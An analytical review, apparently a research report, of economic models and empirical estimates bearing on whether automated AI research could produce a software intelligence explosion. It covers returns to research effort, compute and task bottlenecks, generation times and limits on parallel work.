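| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
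| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Ho and Whitfill, in Chan and colleagues | Three fields of AI | Authors of papers | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Forethought | AI software, growing chip stock | Mixed evidence and judgement | 1 to 4 | None given |
| Forethought | AI software, fixed chip stock | Mixed evidence and judgement | 0.5 to 2 | None given |
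| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI systems | Growth of research inputs | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The intervals cover 90%, except Tadepalli's, which covers 95%. The one for chess follows from its standard error.

Readers can reasonably disagree about which row deserves the most weight. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* favours chess because the chess data are by far the best, and treats the result as weak evidence against an explosion. Forethought gives more weight to computer vision and language models because they resemble the systems that would do the research. The AI data describe the right kind of research, which the chess data may not, but they are less precise. Neither set of data comes close to settling whether r is above 1.

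### Papers, borrowed ideas and growing compute

Most of these estimates use the number of paper authors as a proxy for research labour. Undercounting does not by itself bias r, which depends on growth rates. A count that misses half the researchers every year still has the correct growth rate. The growth rate is wrong only if the number of uncounted researchers grows faster or more slowly than the number counted.

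For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted only authors whose papers were about both vision and deep learning. The simple ratio is 1.45 and efficiency doubled every nine months, so the number of authors must have doubled about every 13 months, or grown nearly 600-fold over a decade. A narrow field can grow that fast because it starts with very few authors. But vision researchers also borrowed ideas from older, slower-growing fields. r would be 2.7 if the effort that mattered doubled every two years, and 0.67 if it doubled every six months, perhaps because each author also became more productive.

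Spillovers of this kind probably bias estimates of r downwards when the count covers only a young, booming field. A broader count could overcorrect by including people whose work had nothing to do with the improvement. The estimate will also be too low if a boom attracts less able researchers, because effective effort then grows more slowly than the headcount.

The US productivity data illustrate a more basic problem. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the full equation to them, they could not reject a λ of zero, which would mean that measured research effort had no influence on productivity (p = 0.13). More effort presumably does help, so the measure is probably poor or the data too noisy. They could reject a λ of zero for chess (p = 0.004), but developers may run more tests when the program looks promising, so that progress causes effort as well as the reverse. The number of tests is also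 a better measure of experiments than of researchers, and a model of automated labour needs the return to researchers.

Growth in computing power probably causes the most serious error in the AI estimates. The compute available for experiments rose along with the number of researchers, but the simple ratio attributes all of the improvement to the researchers. If growth in compute produced half of the improvement in computer vision, the return to labour would be half of 1.44, or 0.72, which is too low for an explosion. Some inventions also help mainly at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings large gains when training compute is high but relatively small ones when it is low. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers could no longer look for easy improvements at scales nobody had tried before.

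This error does not necessarily rule out an explosion, since better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, and AI researchers might learn to choose experiments better. Settling the matter requires a model that treats compute as a separate input. Until then, estimates of r based on a period of rapid compute growth are more likely to overstate than understate its value when the supply of chips is fixed.

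### Whether the estimates measure the right A

The threshold of 1 applies exactly only if A measures inference efficiency, which sets the size of the AI workforce. The estimates for computer vision instead use training efficiency, and those for reinforcement learning use the amount of data a system needs. To relate training efficiency to the threshold, Chan and colleagues assume that doubling it, and using the gain to build a more capable system, is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers. They call this assumption potentially questionable.

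A small departure from proportionality between training efficiency (A) and effective research labour (E) can reverse the result. If doubling A multiplies E by only 1.62, E is proportional to A^0.7, and progress accelerates only if 0.7 × λ is greater than β. This raises the threshold for r from 1 to 1.43, just above Chan and colleagues' average of 1.39. The threshold falls below 1 if greater capability is worth more than greater numbers, as it would be if no number of mediocre researchers could replace a brilliant one.

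Even efficiency is hard to measure. According to Tadepalli, existing estimates of its growth differ by a factor of ten. In the simple formula, r is proportional to that growth rate, so if efficiency has grown half as fast as estimated, r is half as large.

The past may also be a poor guide because r can change. A program that already uses its hardware perfectly cannot improve, so r must fall below 1 before software reaches its physical limits. Forethought sees no particular reason to think those limits lie just above the first systems that can automate AI research, since those systems will probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses by adulthood.

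Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested equations like Jones's mostly against growth of a few percent a year, whereas growth in an intelligence explosion would be many times faster. The equation has no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it predicts that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes.

An average date is misleading when r could be on either side of 1. If A starts at a pace that would double it in 4.5 months, the singularity comes after 16.65 months when λ − β is 0.39, after 14 years when it is 0.039, and after 139 years when it is 0.0039. Li and colleagues prove that if values of λ − β just above zero are about as plausible as slightly larger ones, the average waiting time is infinite, even among the cases in which an explosion is certain. A forecaster should instead report the probability of reaching a given level of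 AI by a given date.

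## Adding limits from compute and from tasks AI cannot do

The fully automated model assumes that research requires only researchers, and that AI can do all of their work. In practice, AI companies also need chips to run experiments, and people still do part of the research. A shortage of chips or people could hold back progress even if r, the returns to research effort, is well above 1. The size of this effect depends on how easily a developer can replace the scarce input with more abundant ones.

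### How a fixed input caps output

Economists usually describe such limits with the constant-elasticity production function. If K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour, human or AI, effective research effort is

E = (w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

K and L both start at 1, and w is compute's share of research spending at that point. The elasticity of substitution, sigma (σ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more labour per unit of compute.

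If σ and w are both ½, for example, effort is 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L). With K fixed at 1, increasing labour L from 1 to 10 raises effort from 1 to 1.82, and increasing it to 100 raises effort to 1.98. No amount of labour can raise effort to 2, because 0.5/K stays at 0.5.

The table gives effort for several values of σ, with compute fixed and w at ½.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
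|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | No limit |

Effort has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1. If σ is only slightly below 1, the ceiling is high and has little effect until labour has grown enormously.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this function to examine an argument by Epoch AI. Epoch AI had cited a study of US manufacturing plants that estimated σ for labour and capital at 0.7. If AI research were similar, software progress could never exceed about six times its current pace, however many AI researchers were added. Forethought reports that economists' other estimates imply ceilings between about 2 and 100 times the current pace.

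These ceilings are sensitive to the assumption that w is ½. Ho and Whitfill guess in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending at AI companies, which would lower the ceiling for a σ of 0.71 from 5.7 to 2.8. The ceilings also apply to effort, which equals the pace of progress only if no work is duplicated. If the duplication parameter λ is ½, a ceiling of 32 on effort means a ceiling of 5.7 on the pace.

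If ideas get harder to find, a ceiling on effort also rules out a lasting acceleration, because once E stops rising, the growth rate of A falls with every further gain. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the condition for an explosion when AI can fully replace human researchers but compute is fixed. If σ is above 1, the condition is still λ > β. If σ is exactly 1, it is (1 − w) × λ > β. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that further percentage gains get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of humans could then set off an explosion without AI.

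Even in the middle case, a w of two-thirds cuts r to a third of its value. Ho and Whitfill note that this puts all their estimates of r below 1. Their estimate for language models, for example, falls from 1.9 to about 0.6.

### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for AI research itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year. They combined headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of training compute, and filled many gaps with guesswork. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages. If the companies were minimising their costs, σ can be inferred from how much their compute per employee changed in response.

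The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Each time the price of compute halved relative to wages, companies used about six times as much compute per employee, so compute took a growing share of their spending. If labour and compute were hard to substitute for each other, the share spent on wages would have grown instead. On this evidence, compute would not prevent an explosion, and the outcome would depend on whether λ is greater than β.

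Their other version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training run, so it measures the compute input as research compute divided by the compute of that run. A company with enough research compute for three such runs can run three full-sized experiments, or 3,000 experiments a thousandth of the size if those are informative enough. Training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

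With this input, the estimate of σ is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, labour and experiments would have to be used in fixed proportions, so a million AI researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more near-frontier experiments.

The two versions give opposite answers because one uses raw compute as the input, which was getting cheaper, and the other uses near-frontier experiments, which were getting more expensive. In both, companies shifted spending from wages towards compute. With raw compute, they were moving towards the cheaper input, as they would if it could easily replace labour. With near-frontier experiments, they were spending more on an input as its price rose, which suggests that they could not do without it.

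Whitfill and Wu see an argument for each specification. The baseline, which uses raw compute, has better data. But controlling for the size of training runs completely changes the estimate, which should not happen if raw compute is the right input.

The second version's estimate is less reliable than its small standard error suggests, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. Instead, they took OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research to training compute spending, 1:3 according to one press report, and applied it to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant in their data, apart from any fixed allowance for learning from smaller ones, so the data cannot show how companies cope with fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

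The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, and that experiments and other training used the other 90%. That is a ratio of 9:1 instead of 1:3, although the two sources may draw the line between research and training differently. The error would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

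The baseline estimate also depends heavily on the method and data used. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but it is below the threshold of 1. The practical difference may be small, since with w at ½, a σ of 0.89 still allows effort to rise more than 300-fold. Data from 2020 onwards give a σ of 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with values on either side of 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

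### Whether experiments have to grow with the largest models

Since the two estimates conflict, much depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give reasons to doubt that they can. They retrained older language model designs with and without particular inventions and projected the results to the largest training runs. According to Tadepalli's summary, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, with inventions whose benefit depends on scale contributing a factor of 2,700 and everything else only about 2.6.

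An invention of this kind can look modest in a small experiment, so a developer may have to use a lot of compute to find out whether it works. Gundlach and colleagues warn that algorithmic progress could slow substantially if compute stopped growing. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* makes a similar argument and credits the transformer with a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale.

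In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) instead examined how much compute inventors had used. He traced 36 inventions behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, to the papers that introduced them. About half would have been possible with the computation used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, or with eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and could be checked without training a model. Even the transformer, whose benefits grow greatly with scale, came from experiments on a single machine with eight chips.

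However, the experiments did get bigger. The computation they used grew 2.5-fold a year, excluding experiments that used a negligible amount. Leading training runs grew faster, at four- to fivefold a year according to Cunningham and colleagues, so experiments became smaller relative to the models they were meant to improve. This counts against the strict view that experiments must grow as fast as the largest runs.

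Barnett's figures probably understate the compute that research needs, because they leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and unpublished work inside closed companies. Inventing something can also take much less compute than finding out which of a hundred inventions is worth using in the next large model. But the researchers would have found ways to use less compute if they had less, so the amount they used is not the minimum they needed.

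Forethought makes a historical argument against the near-frontier version. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. The growth in training compute weakens this argument because, if most measured efficiency gains depend on scale, it may have raised measured progress enough to hide a slowdown in discovery.

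With a fixed stock of chips, the dispute is over how much better algorithms increase the number of useful experiments. If each doubling of A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many useful experiments, effort doubles for every value of σ, and the condition for an explosion returns to λ > β. If the number of useful experiments grows only with the square root of A and σ is below 1, effort eventually grows with the square root of A too, and an explosion requires r to exceed 2. If every informative experiment must use the same fraction of the chips no matter how good the algorithms become, the number of experiments is fixed and the ceiling remains.

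Forethought expects gains in experimental efficiency and gives other reasons to think σ is higher in AI research than in manufacturing. Economists usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Their data also show the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Forethought cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Abundant labour could also redesign the research process to need less compute.

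Forethought considers it implausible that unlimited labour would speed up AI software progress less than tenfold, so it thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year, despite limited compute. The low end of the range for σ still matters fairly early, since with 1,000 times the labour, a σ of 0.83 gives about a third as much effort as a σ of 1.

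Experiments could settle more of this than further argument could. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### When AI can do only part of the research

Like compute, research tasks that AI cannot speed up could become a bottleneck. As AI speeds up other tasks, the remaining ones take up a growing share of the time and cost. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it for services such as live music. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several growth models in which steps that are hard to improve limit what AI can do for research. It also mentions a 2026 model in which a singularity is possible despite such bottlenecks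 if automation advances fast enough.

Tadepalli works out how fast that would have to be within AI research. He objects to the usual single measure of research labour because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

In Tadepalli's model, research consists of tasks arranged on a line from 0 to 1. People can do all of them, while AI can do only those up to a point, α, which is the automated share. L is the number of human researchers. X is the amount of work that AI can supply on a fixed stock of chips, measured in researcher-equivalents. The developer divides people and chips among the tasks to get the most research done. As long as X is large enough relative to α for people to work only on tasks that AI cannot do, total research capacity is

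R = (α^(1/σ) × X^ρ + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

This is the constant-elasticity function again, except that the weights shift from people to AI as α rises. Here σ, which is below 1, measures how easily output on one research task can make up for a shortage on another. The table shows R for 100 human researchers when σ is ½.

| AI work, in researcher-equivalents | 50% of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
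|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 360 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 9,000 | 396 | 5,263 | 9,100 |
| Unlimited | 400 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Efficiency gains alone soon add little capacity. With half of the tasks automated, raising AI's work from 900 researcher-equivalents to infinity increases capacity only from 360 to 400, because 100 people still have to do the other half. In general, the ceiling on capacity is L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)). With σ at ½, halving the share of human-only tasks quadruples this ceiling, partly because the same people have fewer tasks to cover.

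Capability gains also stop helping if compute stays fixed. When 90% of the tasks are automated, 900 researcher-equivalents of AI and 100 people supply equal amounts of work to every task, for a total of 1,000. If AI then learns to do 99% of the tasks, the developer gains nothing, because the number of AI researchers hasn't grown. The same chips would have to cover more tasks, and people would have to return to some of the automated ones to keep the work evenly spread.

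A related limit can arise in the software itself. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes, of which AI can improve only one. If each accounts for half the system's cost, making one free only doubles overall efficiency. Progress then comes in a "growth spurt" that ends unless AI also learns to improve the other process. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a system run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

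### The two conditions and their measured values

Tadepalli lets one technology level, A, drive both kinds of progress. AI's work, X, grows as A^η, and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks as A^(−μ). In the long run, research capacity grows at the slower of two rates, that of AI's work or that of the ceiling set by human-only tasks. Once we allow for duplicated work and harder ideas, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these hold:

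efficiency returns = λ × η / β > 1

capability returns = λ × μ / ((1 − σ) × β) > 1

Each doubling of cumulative research effort must therefore more than double both the work AI can do on a fixed stock of chips and the human-task ceiling. Some research tasks can remain human-only at every date, as long as their share shrinks quickly enough. A very high return on one cannot make up for a low return on the other.

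Tadepalli estimates both returns from growth rates, measured on a logarithmic scale where 0.69 a year means one doubling a year. He puts growth in research effort at 0.86, based on staff numbers at leading companies. He puts growth in efficiency at 0.92, a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the falling price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions with open-weight models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The efficiency returns are therefore 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07.

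Calculating the capability returns requires knowing how fast the automated share grows, which nobody has measured directly. Tadepalli infers it from METR's time horizons, which are the length of task that AI completes half the time. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than the horizon and that only humans can do the longer ones. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software.

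He then needs to know how much research work lies in longer tasks. He assumes a Pareto tail, which means that each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work. In his baseline that fraction is 60%, corresponding to a tail index of 1.31. If 40% of working hours were still human-only, one more doubling would leave 16%, and another would leave about 6%. With σ at 0.61, the capability returns are

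(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86)

which is about 3.45, allowing for rounding.

To represent uncertainty, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times.

| | Baseline | Median draw | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

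Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws. Capability alone is sufficient in 37%, efficiency alone in 7%, and neither in 7%. Median capability returns are well below the baseline because the ranges for σ and the tail index extend much further down than up.

The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is more robust than the 49% figure. Efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of the draws, and any error in the growth of research effort affects both equally. The rate of efficiency progress is also the uncertainty that matters most to whether an explosion occurs. Learning that rate alone would remove 45% of the variance in the outcome, compared with 24% for learning all five other inputs. An explosion occurs in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

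### Why 49% is not a probability

The 49% is a share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence. He says it is not the probability of an explosion. Other defensible ranges would change the figure a lot, because the central estimate of the efficiency returns is so close to 1.

One of his four efficiency estimates, for example, is the small part of Gundlach and colleagues' gain that does not depend on scale. It is only 0.09 a year, compared with 0.92 to 1.17 for the other three. Without it, the efficiency returns rise to 1.26, and the efficiency condition holds in about 70% of draws instead of 56%. Using it alone would give returns of 0.10 and make an explosion almost impossible. That would be too pessimistic, since a new invention can still bring large gains at the scale developers have already reached. At the high end, Cunningham and colleagues list a 2026 estimate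 that algorithms as a whole improve tenfold a year. That estimate is for training efficiency, but if the efficiency of running AI systems had improved equally fast, the efficiency returns would be 2.7.

A draw can count as an explosion even if growth accelerates too gradually to compress years of progress into months. With efficiency returns of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research effort eventually raises the growth rate by only about 5%, so the growth rate would take roughly 14 such doublings to double.

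On the capability side, the result depends heavily on the Pareto tail, which Tadepalli fitted to just 15 tasks longer than four hours. None had a measured length above 18.5 hours, so the data do not cover the projects of weeks or months that make up much of research. Fitting the tail from one hour upwards lowers the index from 1.31 to 0.52 and reduces the capability returns to about 1.4. If σ were also zero, the returns would be about 0.5. No one has estimated this σ, and its baseline value comes from a model of automation across the whole economy.

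The condition on the tail also requires that no research tasks stay with people permanently. If people had to do 5% of tasks forever, with σ at 0.61, research capacity could still grow to about 2,000 times what the human researchers achieve alone. It would then stop growing, and progress would slow. With σ near zero, it would stop at 20 times. The long-run conditions are therefore a poor guide to how large a temporary acceleration could be.

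Treating time horizons as a measure of the automated share is just as questionable, because it assumes that the tasks that take people longest are also the hardest for AI. Choosing which experiment to run next may take an expert ten minutes and still be beyond a system that can write code for a day. METR's test tasks are also tidier than real research, averaging 3.2 out of 16 on METR's measure of messiness.

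The model's measure of capability is also limited to tasks that people can already do. If AI became better than any human at choosing research directions, the model would count this only as greater efficiency at that task. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which some other forecasts emphasise.

The most important omission from Tadepalli's model is compute for experiments. The model's chips only run AI researchers, so these researchers never have to wait for a test of their ideas. Counting experiments as part of past research effort also changes how fast that effort grew. With Ho and Whitfill's figures, its growth rises from 0.86 to 1.15 a year, which lowers the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80. Tadepalli includes 1.15 only as the top of his range.

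That adjustment corrects the analysis of past progress, but projections of future growth still omit the bottleneck. If experiments are hard to replace and better software does not reduce the compute they need, growth eventually slows even when both of Tadepalli's conditions hold. A developer with a fixed number of chips would also have to divide them between running AI researchers and testing their proposals, a choice Tadepalli leaves to future work.

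## How long each round takes and how much work can run in parallel

Equations such as dA/dt = A² assume that each improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, an improvement does little for research until a developer has built it into a working system, which can take months. Suppose that A starts at 1 and a developer releases one new system a year, so research runs at a constant speed between releases. If that speed equals the value of A at the last release, A reaches 2 after a year, compared with 2.7 under instant feedback. If the speed equals the square of that value, A still reaches 2 after a year, but under instant feedback it would become infinite by then.

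Ord makes this wait an explicit parameter called the generation time, the time needed to go once around the loop in which AI improves AI. Every feedback loop has a generation time. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to cross the gap. Steps this short hardly matter, so a continuous equation describes the howl well enough, but it may not do so for a loop that takes months.

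### Ord's model of separate rounds

In Ord's model, AI improves in rounds. If A_n is the AI level after n rounds, then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

where f gives the gain from a round that starts at that level. Round n takes a time T_n, which can differ from one round to the next. Ord proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold. The generation times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … must add up to a finite total, and the gains must together exceed every limit.

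The theorem holds because each round adds a finite amount to A, so A can pass every finite level only after infinitely many rounds. Those rounds can all finish before a finite date only if their lengths have a finite sum. If they do, and the total gain has no limit, A passes every finite level by that date. The theorem serves the same purpose for discrete rounds as the integral test does for continuous equations.

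In the three cases below, A starts at 1 and the first round takes a year.

| Rounds completed | Every round takes one year and adds A² | Round n takes 1/n years and doubles A | Each round takes half as long as the last and adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year, A = 2 | 1 year, A = 2 | 1 year, A = 2 |
| 5 | 5 years, A = 3.3 million | 2.3 years, A = 32 | 1.94 years, A = 6 |
| 10 | 10 years, A has 209 digits | 2.9 years, A = 1,024 | 17 hours short of 2 years, A = 11 |
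| 20 | 20 years, A has about 213,000 digits | 3.6 years, A = 1 million | 1 minute short of 2 years, A = 21 |
| Singularity | Never | Never | After 2 years |

If each round takes a year, no gain per round is large enough to produce a singularity. Ord also considers adding e^A to A in each round. A passes 3 × 10^19 in the third round and has more than 10^19 digits after the fourth, but is still finite.

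If the nth round takes 1/n years, each round is shorter than the last, but the total time grows without limit. The first thousand rounds take 7.5 years and the first million take 14.4 years. If the times shrank slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, infinitely many rounds would take about 101 years in total.

If each round takes half as long as the one before, a fixed gain per round is enough for a singularity. Solomonoff's computing example works because its rounds shorten in this way. The theorem also explains Moravec's finding that a singularity requires speed to rise more than proportionally with knowledge. If the machines of generation n are n times as fast as the first, round n takes 1/n as long as the first round and there is no singularity. If they are n² times as fast, all the rounds together take only 1.64 times as long as the first.

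An analyst who tracks only the doubling time can miss this distinction. In the case with yearly rounds, A doubles more than 21 times during the sixth round, or about once every 17 days on average. The doubling time falls towards zero, so the analyst might expect a singularity, even though each round still takes a year.

Ord concludes that a singularity is harder to achieve than it is in continuous models. This is only mildly reassuring to someone worried about the effects of AI, because the first column shows more progress than anyone could cope with, even without a singularity. The generation time is more useful as a limit on pace. If each round takes three months and each system is at most twice as good as its predecessor, A can rise at most 16-fold a year, however many researchers there are.

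### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. If each round multiplies A by the same factor, he expects an explosion to go through four phases. Growth is exponential at first, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over the work, rounds get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, A levels off as it nears a ceiling.

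Suppose, for example, that every round doubles A. The first round takes 12 months, and each later round takes 25% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. The first nine rounds take about 44 months and raise A 512-fold. After that, each round takes one month, so A rises 4,096-fold each year. Without the minimum, A would reach a singularity at 48 months.

An observer in month 44 could not tell which of these two paths AI was on, because they are identical up to that point. Disappointing returns wouldn't rule out an explosion either, since larger gains or shorter rounds later could make up for them. Ord still counts accelerating returns over a limited range as some evidence for an explosion. He would also ask how quickly and how far the generation time can fall, and he suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

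Progress can also be dangerously fast without the curve changing shape. If AI made all research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stayed constant, each year would bring ten years of progress at the human pace.

### Loops that take seconds and loops that take decades

AI can improve AI through many loops at once, and in Ord's examples one round takes anywhere from seconds to decades. Within seconds, an AI agent can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Improving pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, takes months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, could take decades.

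The fastest loops are also the narrowest. Suppose an agent improves its scaffold every minute, first by 20%, then by 10%, with each gain half the previous one. The scaffold would never become even 1.5 times as good as it was at the start. If the rounds kept getting shorter, such a loop could satisfy Ord's condition on time and still fail his condition on gains. To go further, the developer would have to change the model itself.

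Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, examines how much the time needed to train new models would slow software progress. Its best guess is that, without retraining, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. In Jones's equation, this corresponds to λ − β = 0.2.

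To double the pace of the whole loop, a developer must also halve the training time. It can do this by using one further doubling of training efficiency to build an equally good system with half the compute, instead of a better one with the same compute. The pace of the loop then doubles after every six doublings of efficiency instead of five. With Chan and colleagues' value for λ − β, 0.39, the number of doublings needed rises from 2.6 to 3.6. In an extreme scenario where a single doubling would have been enough, it rises to two. Retraining therefore slows the acceleration, especially in the most explosive scenarios, but does not stop it.

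This calculation assumes that developers have been shortening their training runs all along. Forethought also built a spreadsheet model in which full automation arrives when software progress is already about ten times as fast as today, but the latest training run took 100 days. The table gives the months from full automation to the singularity in that model, with a 30-day run for comparison.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Initial run of 30 days | Initial run of 100 days |
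|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining now makes the explosion take 2 to 3.5 times as long. The true delay could be longer, because in the spreadsheet the developer keeps training the same system and applies each new algorithm immediately, which is faster than starting every system from scratch. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs have become much shorter beforehand or other sources, such as post-training, provide large gains.

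Developers might not choose shorter training runs even if they were possible. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how the company matched the text prediction of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about 50 times less computation. A saving of that size could in principle cut a 100-day run to two days. Magic instead scaled up its training tenfold and got a better model. Some savings also reduce computation more than time, because each training step depends on the one before.

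### Whether post-training avoids the slowest loop

A developer can put off pretraining for a while by improving its existing system. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, turns a pretrained model into one that can reason and use tools, and it can be quick. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*, OpenAI had just finished pretraining a model in March 2026 when Altman told staff to expect a very strong system within "a few weeks".

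Developers can also repeat post-training on the same base model. The blog post *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* estimates where AI models' knowledge ends by quizzing them about dated events. The results suggest that Anthropic's models from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards all came from one pretraining run, though the author calls this speculation. Mowshowitz infers from OpenAI's perplexity figures that the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

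If so, the faster loops sustained progress for nearly three years, longer than many modelled explosions last, but at the pace of human research. If AI had made that research ten times as fast, the same gains would have taken less than four months, about as long as one pretraining run. Post-training could therefore sustain the early part of an explosion, but how much more progress it could produce without a new base model is uncertain.

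Pretraining has also become more important again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR calculate that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Shorter rounds and larger gains per round could each cause this, and we can't tell them apart from the loss figures alone. The acceleration might also be a measurement artefact, as Ord has suggested. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of text.

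Companies can also lengthen a round on purpose. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay does not apply to all of Anthropic's research, so it probably sets progress back by less than six weeks.

### How many researchers can work at once

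A developer can shorten each round or put more researchers to work in it. Jones's equation allows for duplicated work, but it still implies that adding effort speeds up progress without limit. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, considers this implausible. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Some of their work may also be redundant, since a second team that produces the same blueprint adds nothing.

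Trammell therefore adds another input, parallelization technology, meaning the tools for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. Examples include a simulator good enough to test many changes to the factory at once, and the software that coordinates teams of AI agents. A simple way to write his idea is

E = min(N, P)

where N is the number of researchers and P is the largest number that current tools can put to use. If P is 10,000, going from 1,000 to 10,000 researchers raises effort tenfold, but going from 10,000 to a million adds nothing. Trammell thinks that N has usually been the smaller of the two in the past. If he is right, historical estimates of r, the returns to research effort, contain almost no information about P.

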